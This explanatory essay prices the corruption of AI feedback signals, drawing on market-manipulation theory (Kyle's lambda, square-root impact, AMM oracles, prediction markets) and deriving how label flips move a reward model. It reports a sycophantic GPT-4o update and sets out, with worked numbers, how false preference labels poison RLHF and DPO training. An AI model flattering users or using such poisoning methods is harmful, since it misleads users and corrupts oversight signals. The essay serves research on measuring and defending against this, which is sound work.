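# Measuring the cost of corrupting AI training and oversight signals

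## What is a feedback signal, and what does it mean to price its corruption?

Companies that build AI systems such as chatbots depend on judgments of the systems' answers, first to guide changes during training and later to rank the finished systems against competitors. A feedback signal is any label, vote, rating or grade used for either purpose. Some signals come from paid raters, some from the public, and a growing share from other AI models.

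Someone who can insert false judgments into a feedback signal can skew the system that learns from it or the ranking based on it. People in finance have long asked how large an order it takes to raise a price by a given amount. A few research groups have begun to ask, similarly, how many false labels or votes it takes to skew a system or ranking.

### Paid labels, public votes, model grades

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a rater preferred. *Preference Data*, an online textbook chapter by Nathan Lambert, describes how developers buy these labels. The developer signs a contract with a data vendor, the two agree on detailed written instructions, and the labels arrive in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks. Raters often mark a point on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but training commonly uses only which answer they preferred.

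Public votes take much the same form but reach the developer by a different route. On Arena, a website that ranks AI models, an unpaid visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Only votes cast before the site reveals the names count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*, and a model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears there. The ranking exists to judge models, but the votes also influence training. LMArena, as the company was then called, wrote that its users' preferences had already changed how developers train models, and that it shares some of the data with them.

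Public feedback sometimes feeds directly into training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal. The updated model was so sycophantic that OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Although no attacker was involved, the episode shows that a public signal's influence depends on how much weight the developer gives it relative to other signals, which an outsider usually cannot see.

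Model grades come from a model grader, an AI model that scores or compares the outputs of AI models. *Rubricon* (2026) used a commercial model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, to score a smaller model's answers to health questions during training, and again to score the held-out test, though against expert-written checklists. A flaw in that grader could have affected both the training and the test results. Graders do have flaws. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) tried five candidate graders on 40 sample answers to medical prompts, and the best one's judgments correlated with reference judgments at 0.714 on average.

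### From one label to a trained model

Suppose a rater compares two answers to a question about removing a wine stain and prefers answer A. The record joins thousands of others, and a reward model learns from the whole pile. A reward model is usually a language model that developers have altered to output a single number, a score for an answer. What ties scores to labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the chance that a rater prefers A, with score *a*, to B, with score *b*:

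P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. The RLHF Book points out that only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Fitting a reward model means running the formula backwards, from labels to scores. If 73 of 100 raters prefer A, its best-fitting lead is ln(73/27), or about 1. If ten of those 73 instead report the opposite of what they think, which is called a label flip, the count becomes 63 to 37 and the lead drops to ln(63/37), or about 0.53. Flipping a tenth of the labels therefore removes nearly half the lead. A real reward model scores every answer with the same parameters, so a false label about wine stains can also shift its scores on other prompts. Arena fits the same formula to its votes,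 but it scores whole models instead of single answers.

Two methods use these labels to train the language model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a reward model to the labels, then trains the language model to give answers that score highly, with a penalty that keeps it close to its starting version. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, measured against the starting version. Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms* explains that DPO has the same objective as RLHF. False labels therefore threaten both methods.

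### A minimum over all admissible attacks

The cost of manipulation is the least an attacker must spend to move a signal by a stated amount. Müller, Moumeni and Messaoudi (2026), in *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles*, define it for automated price feeds, and the definition carries over to feedback with few changes:

Cost(*r*) = the minimum of C(*u*) over all admissible attacks *u* for which |S(*u*) − S₀| ≥ *r*

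S₀ is the signal's value under honest input, S(*u*) is its value after attack *u*, C(*u*) is the cost of that attack, and *r* is the shift the attacker wants. Because the cost of a shift is the minimum over all attacks that achieve it, a larger shift never costs less than a smaller one, and allowing the attacker more kinds of move never raises the cost.

The cost therefore depends on which changes count as admissible. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) lets the attacker flip labels but not change the prompts or answers. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) covers attackers who add comparisons, and leaves flipping to future work. The number of flips needed can differ widely from the number of additions needed. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites earlier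 theory under which an attacker who can only add false comparisons may need a large number of them.

A small example has exact answers. One hundred people rate something from 1 to 5: ten give it a 1, twenty a 2, forty a 3, twenty a 4 and ten a 5. The mean and the median are both 3. An attacker wants a higher figure and can either add false ratings of 5 or change existing ratings to 5. These are the smallest numbers that reach each target:

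| Target | Added, mean | Added, median | Changed, mean | Changed, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 6 | 40 | 3 | 20 |
| 3.5 | 34 | 40 | 14 | 20 |
| 4.0 | 100 | 41 | 30 | 21 |
| 4.5 | 300 | 80 | 55 | 40 |
| 5.0 | impossible | 81 | 90 | 41 |

With the same honest opinions, raising the score to at least 3.1 takes 6 added false ratings under one rule and 40 under the median. The median does not change for the first 39 false ratings, then jumps to 3.5 with the 40th. For large shifts, the median takes fewer false ratings to move than the other rule.

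The median is considered robust because of settings where a single rating can take an extreme value. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines one such setting, a public registry of ratings for AI agents with practically no limit on the size of a rating. There, one record can move the mean to any value, while moving the median to any value takes about half of the records. A five-point scale rules out extreme values, so the median loses much of its advantage over the mean.

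The same study gives the formula behind the "added, mean" column. With *n* ratings, a current mean *m*, a target *t* and a top rating *M*, the attacker needs *n*(*t* − *m*)/(*M* − *t*) top ratings, rounded up. This number grows in proportion to *n*. With 10,000 honest ratings in the same proportions, reaching 3.5 would take 3,334 false ratings instead of 34. Many real signals can be moved with little input. Even with ratings capped at 100, between 68% and 88% of the agents tested on each blockchain needed five or fewer top ratings to reach an average of 90.

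The cost of corrupting a signal depends on both the aggregation rule and what the attacker pays for each change. For price feeds, Müller and colleagues found the opposite order. Small distortions cost more against a mean than against a median, and at large distortions the mean can become the more fragile of the two. An attacker there pays according to how far each price moves, whereas a false rating of 5 costs the same as a false 4. Prices also have no upper limit, so a single one can be moved much further than a rating can.

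### What a demonstrated attack proves

Nobody can check every possible attack on a reward model, as one can with a hundred ratings. So most published figures are upper or lower bounds on the cost, and the difference between the two matters a great deal.

If an experimenter moves a signal by the stated amount with 50 false labels, the cost is at most 50, since a better attack might need only five. An attack that uses 500 labels and fails does not show that the cost exceeds 500, because a different attack might succeed with 500 or fewer. Showing that the cost is *at least* some number requires a proof, under stated assumptions, that no admissible attack can succeed with fewer labels, including attacks nobody has thought of.

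*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) provides an example of an upper bound. It studies Community Notes, the crowdsourced fact-checks on the social network X, which are published only if people who usually disagree with each other both find them helpful. The paper defines a note's "Manipulation Resistance Score" as the smallest number of extra ratings that would lift it over the publication threshold. Calculating the exact score would require checking every combination of ratings, so the study estimates it by repeatedly adding the single most effective rating until the note crosses the threshold. This method can overestimate the minimum but never underestimate it. By this estimate, up to 10.7% of the notes with below-median quality scores needed fewer than ten extra ratings, and a better search could only raise that share. The figure applies only to the core scoring formula.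 X's live system has further defences, and more have since been added, so it could well be harder to manipulate.

Kusaka and colleagues prove lower and upper bounds on the number of label flips needed to give a reward model the scores an attacker wants. They assume that the attacker can adjust the probability of each label continuously instead of flipping whole labels, and that the developer fits the reward model perfectly to the resulting averages. They acknowledge that practice may differ from these assumptions.

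In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) derive a lower bound on the cost of corruption from a defense. They modify DPO and prove that, whichever labels an attacker flips, if there are at most *K* of them, the trained model stays within a computable distance of the one that ordinary DPO would have produced from clean labels. An attacker therefore needs more than *K* flips to push the model further than that distance. The proof covers a simplified class of models and assumes that training stays close to its starting point. The distance also grows as a certain curvature constant shrinks, and they note that this constant can be small. In that case, the theorem gives a minimum number of flips only for very large shifts, not for smaller ones that are still harmful.

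### Units and attackers

Researchers can report the cost of corruption as a number of labels, ratings or accounts, a share of the dataset, or a sum of money. Converting one unit into another requires more information, such as the size of the dataset. For example, Kusaka and colleagues tested attacks that flip 5% of the labels, which would be 191 labels in their smallest dataset (3,820 comparisons) and 8,040 in their largest (160,800 comparisons).

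Counting the accounts used in an attack leaves out the work of preparing them. In the Community Notes simulation, each of 100 fake accounts first rated 100 other notes. If nine such accounts can change a note's outcome with one rating each, the attack also requires the 900 ratings they made beforehand. Measuring cost in money makes it possible to compare the cost with the gain. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* uses this comparison as its test of soundness, under which manipulation should cost more than it can earn.

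The risk of detection is the hardest part of the cost to estimate. X may suspend accounts that coordinate, and a rater may lose their job, but the probability of either is seldom known. A plain count of flips ignores this risk. It assigns the same cost to the thousandth flip as to the first, although a rater who has contradicted colleagues a thousand times is presumably easier to spot.

Which of these costs apply depends on who the attacker is. An outsider using fake accounts has to create and maintain them, and how much influence the accounts give depends on the platform. Community Notes lets raters choose which notes to rate, whereas Arena chooses the pair of models and hides their names, which makes it harder to target a particular model with a vote.

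A hired rater already has access to the labeling process and is paid to take part. Kusaka and colleagues regard such a rater, who can only misreport preferences, as arguably the most realistic attacker. The rater's assigned share of the work limits the number of false labels, and some of those may never reach training because buyers expect to discard more of the early batches than of later ones for poor quality.

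A model developer may not need false votes to influence its Arena score. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, allows a developer to test several unreleased variants under anonymous labels, see the results privately, receive conversation data and choose which variant to release. Arena defends this as a way to build models that people prefer, and it marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until the model receives enough new votes after release. A cost estimate that counts only false votes would be zero for this practice, whether one considers it manipulation or product testing.

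The data vendor has the widest reach because it handles whole batches of labels. Lambert reports that some vendors breached their contracts by failing to deliver what they had promised until customers threatened legal or financial action, but this isn't evidence that they falsified labels. Outsiders can't easily check for falsified labels because, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Altering one more label costs a vendor almost nothing, but the vendor risks losing the contract, worth around $500,000 for a small one, and any future business from that customer.

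## How do financial markets measure the cost of moving a price?

A data vendor can falsify labels that outsiders never see, so the cost of falsifying them is hard to measure. The cost of moving a stock's price is easier to measure because exchanges record every trade and its price. Researchers can use these records to measure how far the price moves when somebody buys a given amount.

### The order book

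Most exchanges run on an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell, each with a price and a quantity. Suppose the cheapest offers to sell a stock are 100 shares at $10.00, 200 at $10.05 and 300 at $10.10. Someone who wants 400 shares at once buys the first two batches and 100 shares from the third, and pays $4,020. At $10.00 each, they would have cost $4,000, and the extra $20 is called slippage. The cheapest remaining offer is now $10.10, so the purchase has pushed the price up by ten cents.

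Depth is the quantity needed to move the price by a given amount. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) distinguishes it from tightness, the cost of buying and promptly selling again, and from resiliency, the speed at which a price recovers from a random shock. Depth determines how much a manipulator has to buy, tightness affects the cost of exiting the position, and resiliency determines how long the false price lasts.

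The visible order book is a poor guide to depth because large investors usually split their orders into small pieces and submit them over hours or days, and other traders post new offers as the price moves. Estimating how much a large purchase moves the price therefore requires either a theory of how other traders respond or data on many orders.

### Kyle's lambda

Kyle's theory explains why orders should move prices. A share has an eventual value *v*, which follows a normal distribution with mean *p*₀ and standard deviation *s*. An insider knows *v* and buys *x* shares. Noise traders buy or sell for reasons unrelated to *v*, and their combined order *u* follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation *n*. Market makers, the dealers who take the other side, see only the total *y* = *x* + *u*. They set the price equal to the value they expect given that total, so they break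 even on average.

Suppose the market makers' rule is a straight line, *p* = *p*₀ + λ*y*. The insider's expected profit is then (*v* − *p*₀ − λ*x*)*x*, since the noise traders' order averages zero. This profit is greatest at

*x* = (*v* − *p*₀) / 2λ

The insider therefore buys more when the share is worth more, and less when λ is high. Now take the market makers' side. Their best estimate of *v* given *y* is also a straight line, and its slope is the covariance of *v* and *y* divided by the variance of *y*. Writing β for 1/2λ, this gives

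λ = β*s*² / (β²*s*² + *n*²)

Replacing β with 1/2λ and rearranging leaves λ² = *s*²/4*n*², and so

λ = *s* / 2*n*

Economists call the price change per share of net orders Kyle's lambda (λ). It equals half the standard deviation of the asset's value divided by the standard deviation of noise trading. If these standard deviations are $2 and 10,000 shares, λ is $0.0001 per share. The market's depth is 1/λ, so in this example a net order of 10,000 shares moves the price by $1.

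The formula implies that uninformed trading creates depth. Market makers raise the price after a large purchase because the buyer may know something. When uninformed people trade heavily, more of the large orders carry no information about value, so market makers react less to each one. Doubling the noise halves λ. The insider then doubles the size of each trade, hidden among the extra noise, and half of the private information still reaches the price. In the example, noise traders lose an average of $10,000 per round to the insider.

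Kyle's model contains no manipulator, but it can be used to make a rough estimate of what manipulation would cost. A trader with no private information who wants to raise the price by a dollar must buy 10,000 shares. On average, each share costs a dollar more than it is worth, so the expected loss is $10,000. A two-dollar rise takes 20,000 shares at a loss of two dollars each, or $40,000. In general, a shift of *d* costs *d*²/λ, so doubling the shift quadruples the cost. The calculation assumes that market makers do not suspect manipulation and keep the same λ. If they did suspect it, they would presumably treat large orders as weaker evidence, and moving the price would take more shares.

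Kyle proved that no other pair of straight-line rules is an equilibrium. Monteiro and Tourky (2026), in *The one-period Kyle model has one equilibrium*, proved that there is no equilibrium with curved rules either. The model therefore has a single λ, which matters because analysts use estimates of λ to compare how easily the prices of different assets move. But the result depends on the normal distributions. In a variant that Monteiro and Tourky cite, the value can take only two levels, and the price response to orders is strongly nonlinear.

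### The square-root law

In Kyle's model, an order four times as large moves the price four times as far. In real markets it moves the price about twice as far. The usual formula for the impact *I* of a large order, including all the pieces it was split into, is

*I* = *Y* σ √(*Q*/*V*)

where *Q* is the size of the order, *V* is the volume the whole market trades in a day, σ is the asset's daily volatility and *Y* is a constant. Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, give about 0.5 as the commonly reported value of *Y*. Take a stock with a daily volatility of 2% and a daily volume of $100 million. A purchase of $1 million raises its price by about 0.1%, and a purchase of $4 million by about 0.2%. Under the formula, the first million dollars of an order moves the price about six times as far as the tenth million does.

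The pace of buying has little effect on how far the price moves. Bouchaud and colleagues compare a trader who accounts for 0.1% of market volume with one who accounts for 1%. If both buy the same total, they move the price by essentially the same amount, although the first takes ten times as long.

Sato and Kanazawa (2024) ran the most thorough test in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, using records of every order on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from January 2012 to November 2019. The records included identifiers for individual trading desks, so they could treat a run of consecutive orders in the same direction from one desk as a single large order. They then estimated the exponent of the impact curve separately for 2,299 samples, each covering one stock in one of two periods. An exponent of 1 would mean that impact is proportional to order size,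 and an exponent of 0.5 would mean that it is proportional to the square root of order size.

The average exponent was 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071. Sato and Kanazawa also simulated prices that obeyed an exact square-root law and ran the same estimation on them. The average was again 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.062, so limited sample sizes can explain the small shortfall from 0.5 and nearly all of the spread. The exponent was also close to one half across 1,293 active traders, despite their different strategies. These results are strong evidence, but they cover only one exchange. The constant varied more than the exponent and averaged 0.84 across stocks.

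Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, tested the law on Apple shares and found that a square root fitted the data much better than a straight line. This study adds less evidence because it covers one stock and Vasaikar had to infer which anonymous trades belonged to the same order.

Under this law, doubling the price shift takes an order four times as large. The price follows the same curve while the order is being filled, so the buyer pays an average of two-thirds of the final rise on each share. If the price later falls back to where it started, the $1 million purchase in the example loses about $670 and the $4 million purchase about $5,300. The cost therefore grows with the cube of the shift, compared with the square in Kyle's model.

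These figures may not hold for large manipulations, because researchers have typically observed the law for orders of up to about a tenth of daily volume. In the example, an order of that size raises the price by only 0.3%, so a 20% move is far outside the range of the data.

No one knows why the square-root law holds, which makes it harder to extrapolate. Julius Bonart's *Diffusive in plain sight* (2026) derives it from the fact that price changes are nearly unpredictable, assuming that the market adapts to each participant's trading until no pattern is left to exploit. Bouchaud and colleagues at the hedge fund Capital Fund Management reply that this would require identifying which anonymous trades came from the same participant, and they doubt that the market can do so. On one reading of Bonart's argument, an isolated order should not follow the square-root law. That does not seem to match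 the firm's trading data, which Bouchaud and colleagues are re-examining.

A third group simulated a market and removed its features one at a time (*Order Splitting and Liquidity Replenishment Are Jointly Necessary for the Square-Root Law*, 2026). The exponent moved far from one half only when traders stopped splitting their orders or when new offers stopped refilling the book. If that is right, the square-root law holds only in markets where purchases keep attracting new offers. Nothing refills a finished dataset of preference labels in this way, so there is little reason to expect the law to hold there.

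### Temporary impact and the round trip

Much of the impact is temporary. According to Bouchaud and colleagues, it grows while the order is being filled, peaks near the end and then decays to a smaller permanent level. That level is close to zero when the buyer had no information. In Kyle's model, by contrast, all of the impact is permanent, because market makers never learn whether a particular order came from the insider.

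A manipulator's cost therefore depends on how long the false price has to last. A buyer who needs a high price for one minute, perhaps because a contract settles then, pays once, but one who needs it for a month has to keep buying as the effect of earlier purchases decays. For this reason, Müller and colleagues include a time requirement in their definition of manipulation cost, but they leave calculating good lower bounds over long periods to future work.

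A sensible model of price impact has to rule out price manipulation, because all these costs would be meaningless if a manipulator could push a price up and then sell at a profit. *Cross-impact and no-dynamic-arbitrage* (2016), following earlier work by Huberman and Stanzl, defines price manipulation as a round trip with a negative expected cost. A round trip is a series of trades that ends with the trader holding what they held at the start.

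This requirement is surprisingly strict. Suppose every trade moved the price permanently by the square root of its size, so that buying one share raised it by one cent and selling 100 shares lowered it by ten cents. A trader could buy 100 shares one at a time, raising the price by a dollar and paying an average of 50.5 cents above the starting price. Selling all 100 in one block would lower the price by ten cents, to 90 cents above the start, so the trader would make $39.50 and could then repeat the process.

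If impact were proportional, the block sale would undo the entire rise and the trader would lose money. *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage* (Huberman and Stanzl, 2004) proves more generally that when impact is permanent and does not vary over time, only a proportional impact function rules out such profitable manipulation. Temporary impact does not have to be proportional.

The square-root law is compatible with this theorem, despite seeming to violate it, because the law describes the peak impact of a whole order, and much of that impact is temporary. *A fully consistent, minimal model for non-linear market impact* (2014) models a book of hidden orders that yields square-root impact, and proves that no closed loop of trades makes money on average. *A Generalized Langevin Model of Latent Liquidity and Concave Price Impact* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in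 which other traders always trade against the displaced price, so the manipulator cannot profit by reversing the trades. Its proof measures costs in logarithms of prices and does not cover costs in ordinary money.

The no-profit condition covers only profits from the trades themselves. A trader can lose $9,000 on a round trip and still profit overall if another contract pays $50,000 when the price is high. This risk is greatest where software acts on a price automatically.

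### A price with an exact cost

An automated market maker is a program that holds reserves of two assets and trades with anyone at a price it calculates from those reserves. Some blockchain lending services use that price to decide when to sell a borrower's collateral. A price feed used this way is called an oracle. Most oracles still collect prices from outside the blockchain, but those that rely on automated market makers are especially useful here because there is an exact formula for the cost of manipulating them.

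The simplest design keeps the product of its two reserves constant. For example, a pool that holds $1,000,000 and 1,000,000 tokens has a price of $1 per token. If an attacker pays in $100,000, the pool holds $1,100,000, and its token reserve must fall to about 909,091 to keep the product the same. The price rises to $1.21. The attacker receives about 90,909 tokens, which are still worth $1 each elsewhere, and so loses about $9,100.

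For a dollar reserve *R* and a price rise of a fraction *e*, the same steps give

Cost = *R* (√(1 + *e*) + 1/√(1 + *e*) − 2)

With *R* = $1,000,000, the figures are:

| Price rise | Paid into the pool | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $4,988 | $25 |
| 21% | $100,000 | $9,091 |
| 44% | $200,000 | $33,333 |
| 100% | $414,214 | $121,320 |
| 900% | $2,162,278 | $1,478,505 |

The cost is proportional to the reserve, so a pool ten times as deep costs ten times as much to move. For small shifts the cost is close to *Re*²/4, which is quadratic, as in Kyle's model, so small shifts are very cheap. *An analysis of Uniswap markets* (Angeris, Kao and colleagues, 2019) therefore concludes that services that read their prices from such pools should not be very sensitive to small price changes. Once the price has tripled, each further increase of the same size costs less than the one before.

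The attacker loses this money only if an arbitrageur, a trader who profits from price differences, sells to the pool first. The arbitrageur buys 90,909 tokens elsewhere for $90,909 and sells them to the pool for $100,000, making a profit of $9,091, which equals the attacker's loss. If nobody else trades, the attacker can sell the 90,909 tokens back to the pool and, where there is no fee, recover the full $100,000.

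Fees raise the amount an attacker must pay into the pool, but they also discourage arbitrageurs from correcting small errors. Angeris and colleagues show that with a 0.3% fee, for example, the pool's price can sit about 0.3% above or below the outside price before arbitrage becomes profitable.

### Combining several pools

An oracle can combine prices from several pools. Müller and colleagues prove how this affects the attacker's minimum cost, starting with pools that nobody arbitrages against each other.

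If an oracle uses the weighted median of pool prices, an attacker only has to move enough pools to the target price to make up half of the weight. Weighting each pool in proportion to its reserves maximizes the attacker's minimum cost for a shift of any size. The attacker then has to move pools holding at least half of the total reserves.

For a weighted mean, weighting by reserves is also best, but the proof covers only very small shifts. The cheapest attack on the mean moves the price in every pool a little, so the attacker has to trade against all the reserves. With nine pools of $1 million each, raising the mean by 1% costs about $223, while raising the median by 1% costs about $124 because the attacker needs to move only five pools.

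Large shifts can reverse the order, making the mean less expensive to move than the median. Suppose one pool holds $1,000,000, another holds $10,000, and the oracle weights them by reserves. To double the median, the attacker must double the large pool's price, which costs about $121,000. To double the mean, the attacker need only multiply the small pool's price by 102, which costs about $82,000. Müller and colleagues use this kind of example to prove that weighting by reserves is not always best for a mean, because it is sometimes better to ignore the small pool altogether.

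The choice between mean and median doesn't matter when arbitrage between the pools is free and immediate. Arbitrageurs then bring all pools to the same price, so the attacker has to move every one of them, and any symmetric way of combining identical prices gives the same result. The single-pool formula, applied to the total reserves, gives the cost. In this model, arbitrage by other traders therefore protects the oracle more than a clever aggregation rule does.

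### Prediction markets and the traders who correct them

Prediction markets offer evidence on how reliably other traders correct a false price. Traders in these markets buy contracts that pay a fixed sum if some event happens, so a price of 40 cents on the dollar amounts to a forecast of a 40% chance. People have long tried to distort these forecasts. Politicians, for example, have bet on themselves to make their chances look better.

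Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea presented the optimistic theory of manipulation in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (2009). They added to Kyle's model a trader who wants the price near a target unknown to the other traders. This manipulator acts as an extra source of noise. Informed traders can earn more by betting against the distortion, so more people find it worthwhile to become informed, and the average price can be more accurate than it would be without the manipulator.

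Early experiments mostly supported this view. Hanson, Oprea and David Porter (2006) ran laboratory markets in which some traders earned more if the price was higher. The other traders adjusted the prices at which they were willing to trade, and the manipulators failed to make prices less accurate. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf (2006) studied a century of election betting and also placed 15 bets of their own in two linked markets on the 2000 US presidential election. Their bets moved prices at first, but prices soon returned close to their earlier levels.

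Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) point out the limits of these studies in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* Laboratory markets differ a good deal from real ones, and in historical cases nobody knows what the price would have been without the manipulation. Two linked markets are also too few to detect small, lasting effects.

Rasooly and Rozzi ran a much larger test on Manifold, a prediction site that prices its contracts with a version of the constant-product rule. They randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. In the first group they bet until each forecast rose by 5 percentage points, in the second until it fell by 5 points, and in the third they placed no bets. They then tracked how quickly other traders closed the resulting 10-point gap between the first two groups.

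Traders closed about a quarter of the gap in the first week and very little over the next three. After 60 days, 5.6 of the 10 points remained, or 5.9 among markets still open at that point.

Manifold runs on a play currency, which users could at the time donate to charity at 100 units to the dollar. Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market that would have cost more than 200 units to move, so each shift cost at most $2, and even that was staked on a bet that might pay out.

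People may be less eager to correct prices for play money. Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the test in 110 markets with a currency that users could exchange for dollars, this time shifting prices by 4 points. The average bet was $15.72 and the largest was $175. Other traders again reversed a substantial part of the change, but throughout the week of observation, prices stayed higher on average where the researchers had bet "yes" than where they had bet "no".

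Correction was stronger in busier markets. In markets with at least the median number of traders, a third of the shift had disappeared after a week, compared with 17% in the others. Where the forecasting site Metaculus carried the same question, 47% had disappeared, compared with 23% elsewhere. Neither difference is statistically significant at the 5% level, but both match the predictions of Rasooly and Rozzi's model.

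Their model suggests that correction stays incomplete because traders have limited money and dislike risk, which limits how far each will trade against the change. In simulations with 11 traders who held a wide range of beliefs, prices recovered by about 40% and then stopped. The more traders treat the price itself as evidence, the less they trade against the change, and if they adopt the market's forecast as their own, the price doesn't recover at all. This may be why small shifts work so well. A forecast of 45% instead of 40% looks plausible, while a jump to 90% would invite scrutiny. Metaculus would help by giving traders a second forecast.

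A false forecast is also less likely to be corrected when the event is far off, because the trader who corrects it is normally paid when the event is decided, and few people will tie up money for years to earn a few cents. Racetrack bets settle within minutes, and in a 1998 experiment by Colin Camerer, the effect of large false bets vanished within about 20 minutes. But Camerer also cancelled the bets before the race, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of quick settlement.

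Correction can fail completely when the manipulator can influence the event itself. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) examines this possibility. If an employee bets that a project will be late and then delays it, the traders who thought the forecast was false and bet against it lose their money.

### Four conditions

These measures of manipulation cost are meaningful only if the signal is a single price, researchers observe many trades, the manipulator pays for the impact, and other people gain by correcting it.

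A change in a single price can be measured with one number. Measuring is already harder with two related stocks, because buying one can move the price of the other, and the no-profit condition then has to hold for every combination of trades in both. A reward model produces a separate score for every possible answer. One false label can raise some scores and lower others, so someone first has to choose which change to measure.

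Measuring how much a trade moves a price takes many trades, because each price change has many other causes. Sato and Kanazawa included only stocks with more than 100,000 large orders, and their estimates for individual stocks still varied noticeably. Rasooly and Rozzi could place their bets at random and still needed hundreds of markets. A developer who collects one batch of labels and trains one model on it has no comparable set of repeated observations.

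A trader who pushes a price up has to pay for the shares bought to move it, and doubling the price change more than doubles the total cost. This cost can therefore be stated in dollars. A hired rater, by contrast, receives the same wage for a false label as for an honest one.

The attacker loses $9,091 in the token pool only because an arbitrageur can collect it. Someone who notices a false preference label has no such trade to make, so unless the developer pays people to find errors, the label stays in the dataset and the attacker loses nothing more.

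## How far does a false label move a reward model?

A false preference label left in the dataset changes the scores of the reward model trained on it. For the simplest kind of reward model, a short calculation gives the size of the change.

### Curvature as depth

A linear reward model represents each answer as a list of numbers called features, such as its length or whether it contains an apology. The score is the sum of the features, each multiplied by a weight that is set in training. For each comparison, let *d* be the preferred answer's features minus the rejected answer's. With weights *w*, the preferred answer scores *w*·*d* higher than the rejected one, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts this difference into the model's probability *p* of that preference.

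Training looks for the weights that minimize a total loss, to which each comparison adds −ln *p*. At the minimum the gradient, which gives the slope of the loss in every direction, is zero. Each comparison contributes −(1 − *p*)*d* to the gradient. If someone flips the label, the two answers trade places and the contribution becomes *pd*. The change is

*pd* + (1 − *p*)*d* = *d*

Flipping a label changes the gradient by the feature difference between the two answers, whatever the current weights are, because the predicted probability cancels out. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* proves this for a simplified form of DPO, where a constant multiplies the difference, and gives a similar result for linear reward models. In more realistic versions of DPO, the change also depends on the model's current parameters.

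After the flip, training moves the weights until the gradient is zero again. How far they move depends on the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly the slope changes as the weights change. With several features the curvature is a matrix *H*, the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)*dd*ᵀ over all comparisons, and

change in *w* ≈ −*H*⁻¹*d*

Inverse curvature therefore does the job of Kyle's lambda, and curvature does the job of depth.

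Suppose 10,000 comparisons each pair an answer that contains an apology with one that does not, and raters prefer the apology half the time. The curvature is 10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2,500, so each flip moves the weight on apologies by 1/2,500, or 0.0004. Five hundred flips move it by 0.2, which corresponds to a 55% preference for apologies. This matches a direct count, since 5,500 of the 10,000 labels now favor the apology. If only 100 comparisons differ in this feature, the curvature is 25 and five flips have the same effect. An attacker who can only add comparisons must add 1,112 to the larger dataset to reach 55%, compared with 500 flips.

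Depth also depends on how much the raters agree:

| Comparisons | Honest preference | Curvature | Movement per flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50% | 2,500 | 0.0004 |
| 10,000 | 90% | 900 | 0.0011 |
| 10,000 | 99% | 99 | 0.0101 |
| 100 | 50% | 25 | 0.0400 |

Near-unanimous preferences produce large leads in score, but a small share of false labels can shrink them substantially. If 99% of raters agree, flipping 100 of 10,000 labels cuts the lead from 4.60 to 3.89. On an evenly split question, the same number of flips creates a lead of only 0.04. Both changes shift the share of raters on one side by one percentage point, so the effects are equal in percentages but very different in scores. Scores matter more for RLHF because they are what it uses to train the model.

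### Thin directions

Counting the comparisons that involve a feature can overstate its depth. Suppose that in 9,900 of 10,000 comparisons one answer is longer and politer than the other, and in the remaining 100 the answers differ only in politeness. Raters are evenly split in both groups. Flipping one of the 9,900 labels in favor of the longer, politer answer raises the weight on length by 0.0004 and leaves the weight on politeness unchanged. Flipping one of the other 100 in favor of the politer answer raises the weight on politeness by 0.04 and lowers the weight on length by the same amount.

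All 10,000 comparisons involve politeness, but only 100 separate it from length. Flipping five of those 100 labels is enough to make the model score the more polite answer above the longer one, although its scores for answers that are both long and polite stay the same.

The formula with *H*⁻¹ takes these differences into account, but worst-case guarantees generally do not. The bound that Yang and colleagues prove divides the change in the gradient by the smallest curvature in any direction. This is safe because it treats every flip as if it pushed in the direction with the least data. In the example, the smallest curvature is about 12.5, so the same rule gives a bound of 0.11 for one of the 9,900 ordinary flips, which is about 280 times the actual movement.

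### Influence functions

Real reward models learn their own features, and their curvature matrices are far too large to write out. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained 42 million parameters of a reward model built from Llama-3-8B, an open language model. The full curvature matrix for those parameters would have about 1.8 quadrillion entries.

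They used influence functions, a tool from statistics that estimates how a chosen quantity *Q* would change if one training example counted slightly more. The formula is

influence on *Q* = −(gradient of *Q*) · *H*⁻¹ · (gradient of the example's loss)

The last two factors, with the minus sign, give the change in the parameters, as in the linear model. The first factor converts this into a change in *Q*, the quantity the developer chooses to measure. Min and colleagues chose the reward model's error on a small set of trusted comparisons.

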